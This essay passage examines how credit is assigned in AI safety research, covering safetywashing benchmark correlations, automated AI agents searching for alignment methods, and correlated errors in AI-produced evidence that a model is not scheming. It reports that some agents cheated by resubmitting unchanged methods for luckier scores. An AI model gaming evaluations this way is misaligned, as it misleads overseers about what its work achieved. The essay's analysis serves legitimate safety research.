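The two agendas that Ngo trusts most also did worst in the detailed reviews covered so far. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that agent foundations would matter, and Google DeepMind concluded that SAEs, for a time the main tool of mechanistic interpretability, were unlikely to transform the field. Ngo could reply, perhaps correctly, that these reviews looked for practical benefits too early. But then his confidence is based on the kind of work the agendas involve and not on their results, which is a reason to fund them but not to credit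 them.

His objection is strongest when a funder demands a theory of change before supporting exploratory work. A mathematician who proves a theorem out of curiosity needs no theory of change and can take full credit for the theorem. The objection is much weaker when researchers already say that their agenda will make AI safe, because they have made a claim about how the work will help, and it is reasonable to ask which steps they have shown.

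### Credit for holding back

Surveys and funders both start from work that somebody has done. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that this leaves out researchers who decide not to do something. At a retreat in early 2023, members of Kulveit's group, Alignment of Complex Systems in Prague, discussed how much better language models might perform if they could write down intermediate thoughts and had software that helped them act as agents. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group did not write them up and kept studying how agents can be made of other agents.

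Kulveit thinks ACS might have grown and made its members richer and more famous if it had pursued those ideas. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding. He says researchers get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

Kulveit's other example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many people admire for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about the company. Kokotajlo had an audience partly because he had worked there. Kulveit suggests that someone with even more foresight and integrity would never have joined, and that hardly anyone would have heard of them. So people who try to reward integrity will tend to notice those who first gained a position they could give up.

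Ngo accepted that the strategy has this drawback, but argued that communities that do give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay smaller. He mentioned MIRI's decision to keep its research private by default, and a researcher known as Janus who, he said, understood the value of having models reason step by step more than a year before the method became widely known. MIRI's secrecy also meant that outsiders could not check the research it started in 2017 and had to take its word for both the steady progress and the failure. Arb uses only public information and moves agendas with no public output that year to the end of its review.

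Restraint is also hard to verify, since anybody can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet. One commenter suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of the idea, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but lets people confirm later that the text existed. Another had considered this and given up, because proving that an idea was good would require researchers to write it up in detail and perhaps run experiments, which is a lot of work for an idea they had decided not to pursue.

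Even when a secret is verified, the effect of keeping it is still uncertain. If another group published the same idea three months later, holding it back gained the world at most three months. Another proposal in the thread was to subtract credit from people whose work does harm. That work can at least be examined, but judging it would require the same guess about what other people would have done, which Christiano and Habryka disagreed about in the case of RLHF. Kulveit reports that ACS's funding has increased since the start of 2026 and that the group is growing fairly quickly, but he doesn't think this changes his argument.

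## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

This year's models may score higher than last year's on a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers) simply because they are usually also better at mathematics, reading and following instructions. It is still natural to credit the safety research done in between, and a benchmark can seem like a fairer way to measure progress than surveys or funders' decisions, which depend on people's judgement.

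An invented example shows how much this can matter. Three models have general capability scores of 50, 60 and 70, and they score 45, 55 and 65 on a safety benchmark. A team applies a new safety method to a model with a capability of 70, and it scores 66. The team can truthfully announce a score 21 points above the first model's. But the three older models all follow the same trend:

expected safety score = capability − 5

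A model with a capability of 70 should score 65 without the new method. The first team's model scored 66, so the method gets credit for one point, and even that may be luck if scores vary by a couple of points from run to run. Suppose a second team applies a different method to the weakest model and raises its score from 45 to 55. That model still scores 11 points lower than the first team's, but the second team's method added ten points.

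### A capability score for every model

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, looked for such trends in real benchmarks. Casper had used a similar term for overselling safety research in general. Ren and colleagues used theirs more narrowly, for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

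Their method has four steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. The main table had 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that each benchmark counts equally.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, and it gives each model a capability score.
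4. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, then compute the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order.

If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, then

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

If all twelve benchmarks were weighted equally, a model one standard deviation above average on each would have a capability score of about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56. The capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, so this single number summarised them fairly well.

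The table shows the main results for chat models. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. They counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
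| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
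| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with general capability. The negative correlations matter just as much for assigning credit. More capable models were more sycophantic, so a method that reduces sycophancy in a strong model has worked against the trend. More capable models also did worse on WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge. That is less surprising, because a model that knows more biology in general will probably know more dangerous biology too.

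#### When the choice of score decides the result

Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured it in two ways, and found that one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other only 20.1%. The first was the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = squared calibration error + average of [*p* × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. A developer could report this difference as better calibration when the first model just knows more. A measure that uses only the calibration error would give both models a perfect score.

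Scores on part of BBQ, a test of social bias, also rise with general capability. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for questions that leave out the information needed to answer and 76.8% for questions that supply it. BBQ includes the second kind as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a safety measure.

A high correlation with general capability is a problem when comparing one year's model with the next, but it does not discredit every experiment that uses the benchmark. Debate researchers, for example, used QuALITY, which has the highest correlation in the table, to compare the same AI judge with and without a debate, so the judge's own capability could not explain the difference.

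Ren and colleagues thought that researchers could not rely on conventions such as holding the model fixed, because people ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular. They also described how work gets credit as safety research "by association", because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. They recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

The paper's most sweeping conclusion is that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding this kind of research, because intuitive arguments are bad at predicting how closely safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The evidence for this is weaker than for the paper's other conclusions. For several research areas, the paper lists arguments, written by one of its own authors, for and against working on them, and then reports the correlations. It would have been more convincing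 to ask alignment theorists to predict the correlations beforehand and score their answers.

### Later tests on newer models

The 2024 figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models such as Llama 2 and early versions of Gemma. They were also uncertain at the time. With 26 independent models, an estimated correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70%, and models from the same developer aren't independent, which adds to the uncertainty. An estimate of 80% has a narrower range, roughly 60% to 90%.

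The closest newer test is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. Some of these correlations with capability were negative, so the benchmarks do not all rise with it. The researchers got similar results when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

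They also found that BBQ's accuracy score behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

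The link with general capability is less consistent in tests of AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four benchmarks for agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe. R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they used safe records alone. The correlation for safe records had been 0.85 across the first nine models they tested. R-Judge's headline score can also mislead for a reason unrelated to capability, since a program that called every record unsafe would have scored higher than five of the 21 models.

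Other results suggest that capability does not explain some differences in safety. Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers with similar scores on knowledge tests could differ considerably in safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found that they measured three separate abilities, so it may be too crude to ask whether "safety" as a whole rises with capability.

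Ren and colleagues suggested that scores on tests of moral knowledge follow general capability more closely than scores on tests of behaviour, but warned readers not to rely on this distinction without measuring. The warning was wise, because the results on agents mostly fit the distinction but Desai and colleagues' results on unsafe behaviour do not.

Even the newer studies may not describe the strongest models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. The typical paper tested models about ten points behind the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among papers that stated when they ran their tests, the gap was only 3.5 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not study safety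 benchmarks specifically, but correlations can change as models improve. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about their 2024 study, Ren and colleagues noted that truthfulness had followed capability less closely in weaker models, and predicted that sycophancy might also follow capability more closely as models improve.

### What a correlation cannot show

Safety work may have raised benchmark scores even when those scores correlate strongly with capability. In the invented example, all three older models might have received safety training, without which each would have scored 30. The correlation between capability and safety would still be perfect, but the whole rise from 45 to 65 would depend on safety training working better on more capable models. The trend is a fair baseline for the new method, which has to beat existing practice, but not a fair estimate of what all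 safety research has achieved.

Researchers need to compare models with and without the safety training to separate the two explanations. Ren and colleagues came close to this by also testing 27 base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among these models, so its scores seem to rise with capability even without that training. The correlation was higher among chat models, at 81.2%, so the training may also have contributed.

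Some safety properties may also really improve with capability. A model that understands instructions better will make fewer dangerous mistakes, which makes its users safer regardless of which research deserves the credit. It could still be more dangerous if someone misuses it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people might judge less safe than GPT-2 because, unlike GPT-2, it could help design weapons.

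Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with scale, and conclude that safety researchers should leave those to capability researchers. They add in a post that the ideal safety technique would make safety rise with capability. This makes credit hard to assign, because if a technique succeeded at this and every developer adopted it, the relevant benchmark would correlate highly with capability and look like safetywashing. Only a record of what happened before the technique spread would show that it deserved the credit.

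The essay *Does Progress in AI Safety Require Progress in AI* describes a related disagreement. One view is that problems such as deception appear only in the most capable models, and that some safety techniques work only on those models. The other is that researchers can make significant advances with weaker ones. If the first view is right, a safety method may not work at all until models improve, as Christiano found with debate and decomposition. Both the method and the model would then contribute to the higher score, and no single percentage could divide the credit between them.

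### AI researchers that improve safety scores

Researchers have reported AI agents that find safety methods by themselves, which makes almost any score easy to raise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and sharing the results. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about half an hour.

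This design largely avoids the trend problem, because it compares the same model before and after training. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the gaps on three benchmarks, its ordinary average would be 34% but its geometric mean only 17%, so the agents had little to gain from improving one benchmark and neglecting another. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

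The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. For each problem, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on nearly all tests in which another AI tried over several turns to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the methods did more than exploit particular benchmarks.

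#### The comparison with people

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents found a method that beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

People could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents saw a score after every attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The result shows that a long automated search can beat a single human guess, but not that the agents are better researchers.

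A second experiment better tests whether the agents need human direction. The team started 30 new runs from human proposals and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But both had read a survey of earlier research, most of it presumably by people, and their methods followed it closely. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on earlier work. When the team removed the survey in a sycophancy test, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each condition only once. Some of the credit for the agents' success therefore belongs to the researchers whose work the survey covered.

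Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which is closer to how developers might use automated research in practice. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. But it had already received some alignment training, and the agent had been trying to improve results on the same kind of audit.

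The paper uses these ten problems because benchmarks already existed for them. It contrasts such problems with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where it is hard to tell whether a method has worked. Success on the ten problems was therefore fairly likely even if AI cannot do the harder kind of alignment research, so it gives only modest support to the claim that AI can automate the whole field.

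### Ten papers that share a mistake

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (including Irving, who co-invented debate) explain what could go wrong with the harder kind. They imagine AI agents doing more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe. They worry that this research could be convincing but wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

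They think AI researchers' mistakes may be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. An AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model under test can see. Because copies of an AI share weights and training data, they may all make the same mistake.

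Their main example is ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is not scheming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts at 50% and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds double ten times and the probability that the AI is safe rises to 99.9%. But if they all depend on the same assumption about how the AI works, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would raise the probability only to 67%. An observer who treated them as independent would then be far too confident, even if every experiment were accurate.

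In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the mistake, but here developers might release a dangerous AI first. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate or amplification, in their current form, can fix this, because these methods assume the answers to smaller questions combine in a simple way. A safety assessment instead has to combine uncertain judgements that may all be wrong for the same reason.

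This argument describes what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Human researchers also share assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody has shown that AI agents are worse in this respect. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the argument by having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with help from AI.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The low rate of detected cheating is reassuring about deliberate rule-breaking, but Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about honest mistakes. With any proxy task, the benchmark may measure the wrong thing, in which case an agent could follow every rule and still produce a misleading improvement.

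### Proposed norms for checking claims

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for alignment papers, including publishing data and code, reporting failures, matching claims to the evidence and inviting others to try to break the result. The requirements become stricter as more depends on a claim. Exploratory work mainly has to label its conjectures and list its uncertainties, whereas a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs independent replication or adversarial testing. The lighter requirements for exploratory work are consistent with the case for judging young agendas leniently.

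In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share that did is 0% to 27.8%. Nine papers discussed their limitations. Navaie coded all the papers alone and presents the figures as only indicative. A larger study with two coders is under way.

The pilot's zero means that none of these papers included independent checks when they appeared, which matters if developers act on them immediately. Others may have checked them later. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, because nobody else has had time to do one. The original paper on Contrast-Consistent Search would probably fail this measure, although several groups tested its claims within about a year.

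Navaie also had raters apply the full set of principles to eight papers, and their agreement was fairly high (0.79, where 1 is perfect). People can therefore use the principles consistently, but it is not yet known whether following them makes research more reliable. None of the principles requires reporting a benchmark's correlation with capability, though the one on matching claims to evidence does require suitable baselines. Chen and colleagues' work will be easier to check independently than some other papers because they have published their code and benchmarks. Another group could repeat their search, give human researchers the same feedback as the agents, and see how much of the lead remains.
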